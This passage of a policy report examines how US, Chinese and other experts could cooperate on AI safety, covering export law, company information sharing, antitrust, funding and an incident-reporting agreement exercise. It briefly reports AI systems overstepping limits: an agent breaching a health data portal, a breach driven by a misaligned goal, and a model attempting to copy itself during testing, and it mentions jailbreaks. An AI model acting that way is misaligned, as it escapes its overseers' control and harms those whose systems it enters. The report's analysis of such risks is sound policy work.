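Something similar had happened in 2019, when the IEEE, the engineers' association, barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers. It reversed the decision within a week, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules. Both organisations initially went further than the law required. Their caution is understandable, because breaking sanctions law can be very expensive and a wrongly excluded author has little recourse.

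A platform can avoid such mistakes by paying for specialist advice and having Chinese and American members read the admission rules before publication. It could also register outside the United States, though American participants would still have to obey American law. Only governments can take an institution off a list, grant it a licence or write an exemption for safety talks.

### What company staff may disclose

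An engineer at a frontier company can usually discuss published work but needs permission to talk about unreleased test results, training methods or security weaknesses. Since January 2026 a California law has protected certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, but it gives them no right to tell a colleague at a foreign laboratory about those risks.

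American companies do share some of this information with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined, and all six members are American, as the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, told a congressional subcommittee (Meserole, 2026). He had earlier helped set up the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue.

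In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. A vulnerability might be a "jailbreak", a prompt that makes a model ignore its safeguards. Information on threats covers people who try to break into or manipulate a model. Dangerous capabilities include helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and acting without human control. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that companies have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security flaws and improved safety procedures.

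That is the Forum's assessment, and outsiders can do little to check it. A commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out that the full agreement is not public, so readers cannot tell whether or how anyone enforces it. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) has asked for clearer legal protections for companies that share information. It also describes voluntary briefings in which a developer tells a government about a new capability or early test results.

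Competitors can therefore exchange sensitive information if they agree in writing on a few narrow categories. But Chinese developers are unlikely to join this arrangement. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect attempts by Chinese companies to copy their models (republished by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*). A Chinese developer that joined would be sharing information with companies that are collecting evidence against its industry. American and Chinese engineers would need another place to exchange even harmless reports.

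### The security case for restrictions

The copying dispute concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but they forbid outsiders from using distillation to build competing products. In February 2026 OpenAI told the US Congress that DeepSeek was using increasingly sophisticated methods to extract data from American models. Anthropic made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*. American companies also warn that a copy may lack the original's safeguards, such as those against helping someone make a deadly pathogen.

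US officials estimate that distillation attacks cost American laboratories billions of dollars a year, according to one anonymous source. The estimate calls for some caution because the companies making the accusations also lose customers to the companies they accuse. The dispute has grown anyway, and Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reported that China had threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

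Theft by insiders is a more traditional danger. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied confidential files about Google's AI computing systems while secretly working with companies in China.

Keeping Chinese scientists out of NeurIPS would not have prevented either kind of leak. Distillation works through access to a model's answers, and Ding took the files from inside the company.

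Conversation can still give away valuable knowledge. An engineer who mentions that a promising training method failed may save a rival months of expensive experiments, and an intelligence officer can use a conference to find people worth recruiting. Limits on what frontier company staff may say about training are therefore easier to defend than limits on who may submit a paper that will be public. A platform can reduce the risk by keeping to subjects that rivals can discuss without leaking secrets, but it cannot assure security services that participants will keep to those subjects in informal conversation.

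### Competition law

Even two American companies have to be careful about what they discuss, because US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Warning a rival about a software flaw rarely does that, but agreeing with a rival to release products more slowly might.

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He called on companies to slow the development of frontier AI until safety research could catch up, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight. He asked the US government to mediate talks between companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day.

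Altman did not think OpenAI had to wait for an antitrust exemption. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

Six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that customers would get less for their subscriptions, according to *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Fortune. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

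The suit may well fail, since publicly praising a rival's essay is not the same as making a deal, but it could still make people more careful. As evidence of earlier coordination, the plaintiffs cite a July 2026 statement in which senior staff of several laboratories called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). A cautious legal department might now tell its staff not to sign the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety either.

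American antitrust officials have shown little interest in an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both new regulation and an exemption, because the two together could protect them from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few companies should not write the rules for AI under an antitrust waiver.

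Officials accept a good deal of cooperation on safety. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said any frontier laboratory with a concern could get a meeting, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, another legal analysis. He alluded to a 2014 statement in which the department and the FTC said sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. By analogy, AI companies can probably exchange incident reports, model vulnerabilities and defensive techniques. Talks about model capabilities, release dates or spending on training are legally riskier.

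In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether AI companies need special protection. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption, but many thought guidance from the agencies would help. One cited a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on competitive bidding that a society of engineers had defended as necessary for public safety. The Chamber chose the experts and published their answers without names, so this was not a representative survey.

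Guidance would give companies only partial protection, because private plaintiffs like the four subscribers could still sue. A Lawfare contributor argued in March that real and perceived uncertainty about antitrust law discourages laboratories from working together on safety. Lehane's account suggests that this uncertainty has not stopped them. It probably matters most when companies want to agree on pace.

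Most groundwork carries less legal risk, since definitions, test methods and formats for incident reports do not normally determine when a product goes on sale. The hacking thresholds that the scientists in London proposed are different, because a company would have to delay releasing a model that crossed one. Companies that agreed on such a threshold among themselves would run a legal risk, but most of that risk would disappear if a legislature imposed the threshold. A platform can have a lawyer check the agenda and can forbid discussion of release dates, but only Congress can create an exemption.

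*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies' planned standards body would follow the example of FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. But a federal agency supervises FINRA, and the companies want no government oversight of their own body. That makes Gomez's objection harder to answer, since smaller developers could face pressure to follow standards written by their largest competitors.

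### Money and representation

A scientist from a poorer country may have a visa and permission to speak but no money for the trip. A lack of computing power also makes it harder for researchers to produce the work that brings invitations. *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?* (Munga, 2026) reports that Africa has less than 1% of the world's data centre capacity and that only 5% of its AI specialists can get the computing power they need.

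These figures measure resources, not attendance, but expert groups also have narrow membership. The contributors to the 2026 Singapore Consensus came from only 13 countries, and Kenya is the only African member of the network of government institutes. Lack of interest does not seem to be the reason, since people from most of the world applied to the UN's scientific panel.

The AI for Good Global Commission, which the UN's telecommunications agency launched in July 2026, does better on African representation. Rwandan president Paul Kagame and Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, co-chair it, according to Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026). The other members include an African Union commissioner and the digital ministers of Namibia, Nigeria and Togo. By Munga's count, Africa has the largest group of policymakers on the Commission.

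Its membership has drawn criticism for a different reason. In July, more than 45 organisations and experts signed an open letter about the "apparent absence of meaningful civil society and academic representation", according to ECNL's *Calling for meaningful civil society participation* (2026). The signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute in London and KICTANet in Kenya. In the letter, ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026), they complained that global forums often invite such groups only to observe, or to comment after others have set the priorities.

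*About the Commission* describes the AI for Good Global Commission as a gathering of leaders from government, business, civil society and international institutions. Academics are missing, but the Commission said in August that new members would join, so the gap may narrow. For expert groundwork, the format matters more than their absence. The members, who include presidents and chief executives, meet once a year and issue calls to action, and they will not write test procedures. The Commission's predecessor, which worked on internet access, made more than 70 policy recommendations over 15 years but missed several of its targets, and only 36% of people in Africa use the internet.

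New forums also strain small governments. Munga notes that the Commission, the UN panel, the Global Dialogue and an older UN digital forum all met in Geneva in the same month, with similar agendas. Holding meetings close together saves on flights, but a ministry with two AI specialists still has to miss some sessions. The open letter's signatories asked the telecommunications agency to explain how the Commission fits in with the other bodies.

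A platform can pay for travel and participants' time, provide interpreters, rotate its meetings among regions, and lend researchers computing power between meetings. A travel grant alone would not let a team like Kenya's run its own tests in the institutes' joint exercises, because testing requires computers and salaries all year.

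## What a working platform would need to do

Few international forums offer poorer countries the computing power and salaries that year-round testing requires, and other useful features vary just as much from forum to forum. The table below compares twelve existing forums. "Some" means a feature is present only in part or only at certain meetings. In the last column, "direct" means governments themselves take part, and "formal" means the results reach them through a written procedure.

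| Forum | US and Chinese experts | Frontier companies | Lower-income countries | Confidential talk | Joint technical work | Regular meetings | Route to governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China official talks | Officials only | No | No | Yes | No | Some | Direct |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to both | Open to them | Yes | No | No | Yearly | Direct |
| AI summits | Some | Yes | Some | Some | No | Roughly yearly | Direct |
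| UN scientific panel | Yes | Some | Yes | Little | No | Yes | Formal |
| International AI Safety Report | Yes | Some | Some | Little | No | Yearly report | Formal |
| OECD and Global Partnership on AI | No Chinese members | Some | Some | Some | Some | Yes | Formal |
| Network of government institutes | No Chinese members | No | Kenya only | Some | Yes | Yes | Direct |
| Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue | Yes | Rarely | No | Yes | Some | Twice a year | Informal |
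| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Yes | Some | Few | Yes | No | Yes | Informal |
| Singapore Consensus meetings | Yes | Yes | Few | Some | Research agenda only | Yearly so far | Informal |
| ISO and IEC's AI committee | Yes | Some | Some | Little | Yes | Yes | When states adopt a standard |
| Frontier Model Forum | US companies only | Yes | No | Yes | Some | Yes | Voluntary briefings |

The clearest gap is confidential technical work that includes both American and Chinese engineers. The government institutes and the Frontier Model Forum do such work without Chinese participants, while the Brookings and Tsinghua teams can talk in confidence but include few engineers. The Singapore meetings come closest because staff of leading companies from both countries contribute. Participants there have agreed on what to study but have not yet tested anything together. Lower-income countries also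 have few seats in forums that build tests, as most of their seats are in forums that discuss or summarise.

A platform is not always flawed because it lacks a feature. For example, an alert line between the United States and China does not need Kenyan staff, though Kenya would want to be told if an AI agent had got into its hospital systems.

It may also be impossible to combine all seven features in one forum. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion about scientific reports in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, after a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and Oxford's AI governance researchers. Including more countries brings political support but slows the work. Relying on peer-reviewed research protects quality but leaves out the newest information, which companies hold. A platform's designers have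 to decide which of these losses matters least for its task.

### Mandate and members

A broad mandate attracts more governments. Pouget and colleagues warned that focusing on the risks of advanced AI could frustrate countries that worry more about missing out on the technology. But each added subject gives governments more to disagree about.

A narrow mandate looks better for work between rivals, especially now. After the September summit, President Trump said the United States was leading by at least a year and added, "I'm not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. That probably rules out a platform for comparing the abilities of unreleased models for now, but not obviously one that drafts an incident-reporting form.

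Military AI probably needs a separate group. The UN panel may not cover it, and people who know how commanders use AI are bound by secrecy rules that would complicate any meeting with civilian engineers.

Whatever the subject, the mandate should name the decisions reserved for governments, such as how many false alarms they will tolerate. Nobody had settled that question in 1958.

Governments are more likely to listen to members they have chosen, but those members may feel less free to disagree with them. Global Partners Digital (2025), a digital rights organisation, argued during the UN negotiations that a purely state-led choice of panel members would undermine inclusive, transparent and balanced governance. An open call can find people ministries do not know, but somebody still has to choose among the applicants, and governments may object to that choice, as Washington did. As a compromise,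 each government could nominate some members and an independent committee could choose the others by published criteria.

Company employees are the hardest case. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article on the OECD's AI site, reported that more than 70% of people with new AI doctorates went into industry in 2022, while fewer than 20% stayed in academia, down from 42% in 2011. A platform that excluded company staff would lose most of the field's recent doctoral graduates.

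Including company engineers invites suspicion, sometimes unfairly. In September 2026 Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive on the UN panel, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the panel, made a similar point at the same event, yet a sceptic might suspect only Barral of protecting an employer. A sensible rule would let company engineers supply evidence and help run tests, but have them step aside when the group judges their own employer's products.

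### Confidentiality and sensitive knowledge

A platform needs different levels of secrecy for different tasks. It can publish definitions and test procedures starting with the first draft, which also helps keep the work within export law. People exploring a possible bargain need at least the Chatham House Rule, and engineers discussing a model's weaknesses need a signed confidentiality agreement.

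Outsiders have little reason to trust a platform's work if they cannot see it. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, want the UN panel to publish meeting summaries, the evidence it receives and its responses to expert feedback. Experts from rival countries would speak less freely if such summaries named them. A platform could instead publish its methods, sources and the arguments on each side of a dispute, without naming who made each argument.

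Companies may prefer to hand sensitive data to an intermediary. Pouget and colleagues suggest that a trusted body could combine data from several companies and remove identifying details before publication. They think government AI safety institutes are well placed to do this, and mention reporting requirements and legal protections as ways to encourage companies to provide accurate information. But combining data works less well in a field with so few companies. If only two contribute to an average, each can use its own figure to work out the other's.

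Arms inspectors have sometimes been able to check one fact while learning little else. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. The banned SS-20 missile looked the same from the outside as the permitted SS-25, but the two carried different arrangements of warheads. Inspectors told them apart by measuring their neutron radiation.

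Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes before they occur. But a tool does exist for simpler questions. A company can give the other side a digital fingerprint of a test log, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the log. The code reveals almost nothing about the contents, but an inspector who later sees the log can confirm it is the original. The inspector would still not know whether the company had run the test honestly.

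A platform can also lose access to a model altogether. In June 2026 a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days, as Tucker and colleagues recount. Anyone who had planned a joint test on them would have had to wait. Open-weight models are more dependable for practice because each participant can keep a copy.

### Staff and money

Even a small platform needs a secretariat to organise meetings, track drafts and chase late replies. It helps if the staff understand the subject. Pouget and colleagues say that knowledgeable staff at Britain's AI safety institute contributed significantly to the first International AI Safety Report.

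They compared three possible hosts for later editions on competence, independence, ability to withstand political disputes, and inclusion of different countries. The OECD did well on competence and had a mixed record on the rest. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, rated highly for independence and inclusiveness, but its competence was uncertain, and it often has to raise money project by project. The network of government institutes seemed well protected from political disputes but included too few countries. That judgment dates from August 2024, and the network has since survived a change of government in Washington, though with a new name and mandate.

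The UN panel depends on shrinking UN resources. IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts* reported that the budget would abolish 2,900 staff positions and that member states owed the UN $1.586 billion in December 2025.

Panel members work without pay. AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* warned that this could make it harder to recruit experts from poorer countries. If each of the 40 members gave 25 working days a year, they would donate 1,000 days in total, equivalent to more than four full-time jobs. A rich university can spare someone for 25 days more easily than a poor one can.

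Planners could avoid some of these problems by estimating the cost of a platform's mandate beforehand. The UN has a procedure for this. In 2024, for example, the Secretary-General submitted the United Nations' *Programme budget implications of draft resolution A/C.1/79/L.39*, a cost statement for a proposed 21-member panel on nuclear war. A similar estimate for an AI platform should include computing power and the time of members whose employers cannot afford to donate it.

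Private donors can act faster than governments, but their money may damage a platform's reputation. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in September that the UN panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it was assessing. The UN General Assembly requires voluntary contributions to be public, which helps outsiders check such claims but does not remove the conflict. For a US-Chinese working group, each government could pay its own experts while a third country, such as Singapore, paid for the secretariat. Neither side could then stop the project by withholding money, though either could still withdraw its experts.

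### Timing, products and the route to a decision

Different products need different timetables. A definition may last a year or two, but a test procedure needs revision with each new generation of models, and a list of emergency contacts needs a drill every month or so. In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed that each working group of the UN panel produce a report, an update six months later, and extra reports on urgent subjects.

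A panel can react quickly to an incident if it accepts less review. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Hugging Face breach combined three conditions: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. An incident form could include a question about each. Officials receiving an alert would then know whether the main problem was the model or the security of the computers it ran on.

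Officials can do more with a form like this, a draft clause, or a tested procedure than with another statement of concern. A list of unresolved disagreements is also useful if it gives each side's reasons.

Someone in government then has to respond. For the incident channel, each lead ministry could name an official who promises to answer every expert proposal in writing within, say, 60 days. The official could reject a proposal, but the answer would create a record that it reached the government, which most unofficial dialogues lack.

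The UN has several ways of receiving expert work. Pouget and colleagues describe one, used for its committee on atomic radiation. Governments review the committee's reports but do not approve them, and the General Assembly then acknowledges the reports in a resolution, which gives them some political standing. Pouget and colleagues doubt this would work as well for AI, which changes faster than radiation science and involves bigger economic interests.

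The General Assembly has also scheduled an opportunity for experts to influence AI policy. The co-chairs of the 2027 Global Dialogue have to consult governments on "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance, and the outcome will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact. Experts who want governments to consider a definition or a reporting format would benefit from having it ready when the Dialogue meets in May.

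Good measures of a platform's usefulness would be how long it takes a technically competent person to answer an unannounced test call, whether another laboratory can repeat a joint test, and how often government documents use the platform's wording. Meetings and participants are easier to count, but the totals are a poor measure of usefulness. The founders should also decide in advance what counts as failure, because otherwise participants can always say that they have influence nobody can see. For example, the platform could be considered a failure if no government has used any of its products after two years.

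### A threshold for the incident channel

It is fairly easy to measure whether two teams working separately would report the same incidents, which is one part of the groundwork. The US-Chinese incident channel, which still has no announced threshold for alerts, is a natural test case.

Suppose that each government appoints a team of engineers, lawyers and emergency planners. Together, the teams write one-page descriptions of 20 incidents, some real and some imaginary, and agree on the facts. Then they separate, and each marks every incident "notify" or "do not notify". After comparing their answers, they define the terms that caused confusion and repeat the exercise. The results might look like this, with invented figures:

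| Invented result | Before defining terms | After defining terms |
|---|---|---|
| Both teams would notify | 8 | 10 |
| Neither team would notify | 6 | 7 |
| Only the American team would notify | 3 | 2 |
| Only the Chinese team would notify | 3 | 1 |
| Agreement | 70% | 85% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.39 | 0.69 |

The teams agreed on 14 of the 20 incidents at first, but they would have agreed on about half by luck alone. Cohen's kappa, which the American psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

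κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance. In the first round, each team chose "notify" for 11 incidents, or 55%. If their answers had been unrelated, both would have said "notify" about 0.55 × 0.55 = 30% of the time and "do not notify" about 0.45 × 0.45 = 20% of the time. Chance agreement is 50.5%. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.505) ÷ (1 − 0.505), or about 0.39, which means the teams achieved 39% of the possible improvement over chance.

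In the second round, the American team chose "notify" 12 times and the Chinese team 11 times. The agreement expected by chance is 0.60 × 0.55 + 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.51, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.51) ÷ 0.49, or about 0.69. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Kappa is most useful when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose that, out of 20 incidents, both teams would report one, neither would report 17, and each team alone would report one of the remaining two. They would agree on 90% of the incidents, but kappa would be only about 0.44, because two teams that rarely report incidents will agree on most of them by chance.

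Twenty cases are too few for much confidence. By a standard approximation, the margin of error is about 0.4 either way in the first round and 0.3 in the second, so the improvement could be partly luck. The teams may also have remembered the answers from their discussion. A real exercise should use more incidents and include new ones in the second round.

The three remaining disagreements would probably be more useful to negotiators than the score. Suppose that only the American team wanted to report an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government health data portal, a real incident that VOA mentioned. Paul Triolo's suggested trigger covers unauthorised access in the United States or China, so it would leave this case out. If both governments wanted to include it, negotiators could add a few words about other countries.

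Suppose only the American team would also report an agent that stopped payments at a port for an hour. The teams may agree on the principle but disagree about how much damage is serious. Experts could estimate how many alerts a year would result from a threshold of one hour, six hours or a day, and the governments could then choose a threshold.

The last case might be a test at an American laboratory in which an unreleased model tried to copy itself but did not escape. The Chinese team would want a report, while the American team would fear revealing what the model can do. The governments would have to bargain, because a better definition would not resolve that conflict. They might agree to report such attempts without naming the company or describing the model's other abilities.

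A high kappa does not prove that the threshold is good. Both teams might ignore a kind of incident that later causes a disaster, or send so many alerts that nobody reads them. But the exercise is cheap, needs no company secrets, and could begin before the two governments decide who will staff the channel.

### Proposals for the wider system

The incident exercise needs only two teams. Pouget and colleagues proposed dividing expert assessment of AI as a whole between two bodies. A UN process would cover a wide range of risks and benefits over several years, with governments closely involved in writing its reports. Independent scientists elsewhere would report at least once a year on the risks of advanced AI. The two would share advisers and hold joint events, but neither would have to wait for the other.

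Governments adopted only part of this plan. They created a UN panel of independent scientists that reports every year. Pouget and colleagues had warned that such a panel might dilute attention to AI risks without gaining the legitimacy of a process led by governments. Attention to risks has not been diluted so far, since Tucker and colleagues complain that the panel gave too much attention to catastrophic risk. The concern about legitimacy looks more justified, because the General Assembly appointed the panel's members but no government has had to accept anything they wrote. The independent report continues, but without the permanent home that Pouget and colleagues wanted for it.

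*Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, Brookings, 2025) favors letting many forums develop and build on each other. It predicts that some will fail and some will duplicate others' work, but that the system as a whole will adapt faster and survive the loss of any one forum. For example, Japan proposed a study of AI to the G7 group of rich democracies in 2016. The OECD took up the work and adopted principles in 2019, which spread to 44 countries and became a basis for a declaration by the G20. China belongs to the G20, so principles drafted without Chinese officials eventually won Chinese support. But a precise threshold would spread less easily than broad principles, because each government can interpret broad principles in its own way.

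Computers can pass messages across the internet because they all follow the same protocols, but an expert group in Singapore has no automatic way to send a definition to the UN or a standards committee. This weakens the comparison with the internet that Kerry and colleagues rely on. Connecting twelve forums directly to one another would take 66 links, and somebody would have to spend time maintaining each one. A small coordinating office would need only 12 links, one to each forum. It could keep a public list of who is working on what and which drafts are ready to use, without running any of the forums.

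Another option is to give the AI summits permanent technical tracks. The Safety Report and the network of government institutes both grew out of the Bletchley meeting and continued when later hosts changed the agenda. The previous, current and next hosts could share a small staff, much as successive G20 presidencies cooperate. Summits provide deadlines and attract company leaders. But a host that wants to announce investments may have little interest in a report on testing failures, and governments that reject a summit's declaration may also stop funding its technical work.

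A body modelled on Pugwash would rely less on governments. Fujimoto and Benz argue that existing arms control is unprepared for military AI and that AI researchers should help lead the necessary research alongside specialists in diplomacy and verification, though they do not propose such a body. The International Dialogues on AI Safety already bring scientists from rival countries together as individuals, as Pugwash does, and standing working groups could develop their proposals between meetings. Such a body could continue when official talks stop, and would cost relatively little. But governments would be free to ignore it, as the US government did with the Pugwash scientists' proposal for sealed seismic stations, and many of the people who know most about frontier AI would need their employers' permission to speak.

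The President of the Republic of Finland launched the most ambitious plan, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), with Norway's prime minister in September 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 22 political leaders endorsed it. They asked UN members to consider creating a body that would write standards, help check compliance, and convene governments whenever AI reached certain levels of capability. The United States and China had not signed it at launch. The statement does not specify the capability levels, so if governments created the body, experts would first have to work out what it should measure.

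### One platform or many, and how fast

A single platform would be easier for a small ministry to follow and for the public to hold responsible. It could also keep definitions consistent across reports, tests and official talks. But one platform is easier to block. If a government withdrew over the choice of members or a trade dispute, all the work could stop at once. Military planners, company engineers and development ministries also need different rules, so a single platform would probably split into separate groups.

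Several linked forums, plus a joint US-Chinese technical group for incidents, therefore look like the better choice for now. The group would fill the clearest gap among the existing forums before there is agreement on a global institution. Its members could come from the companies, government institutes and universities that already take part in those forums. Both governments would have to be willing to let these people meet, and separate forums would be of little use if neither allowed it.

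Adding forums does not increase independence if the same few scientists lead several of them. Organisers could limit how many leading posts one person holds, but few experts have both technical knowledge and diplomatic contacts, so the limit would be hard to enforce.

Legitimacy and speed also conflict. A small group can draft a reporting form in weeks, but countries that had no part in writing it may refuse to use it. Oweke, the former UN negotiator, warns that too much government involvement can damage scientific credibility, while too little can make findings irrelevant to policymakers.

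How much agreement a measure needs should depend on how much harm a mistake would do and how easily people could correct it. The United States and China can try out a reporting form and revise it a few months later. A rule on which countries may build or buy an advanced model would affect far more people and be harder to reverse, so it needs wider agreement from the start.

The two governments could still invite others to test a draft of the form. Teams from Kenya, Brazil or Australia could judge the same 20 incidents within a few days. They might want alerts that neither the US nor the Chinese government had thought to send, such as a warning about an agent that had broken into computers in a third country.
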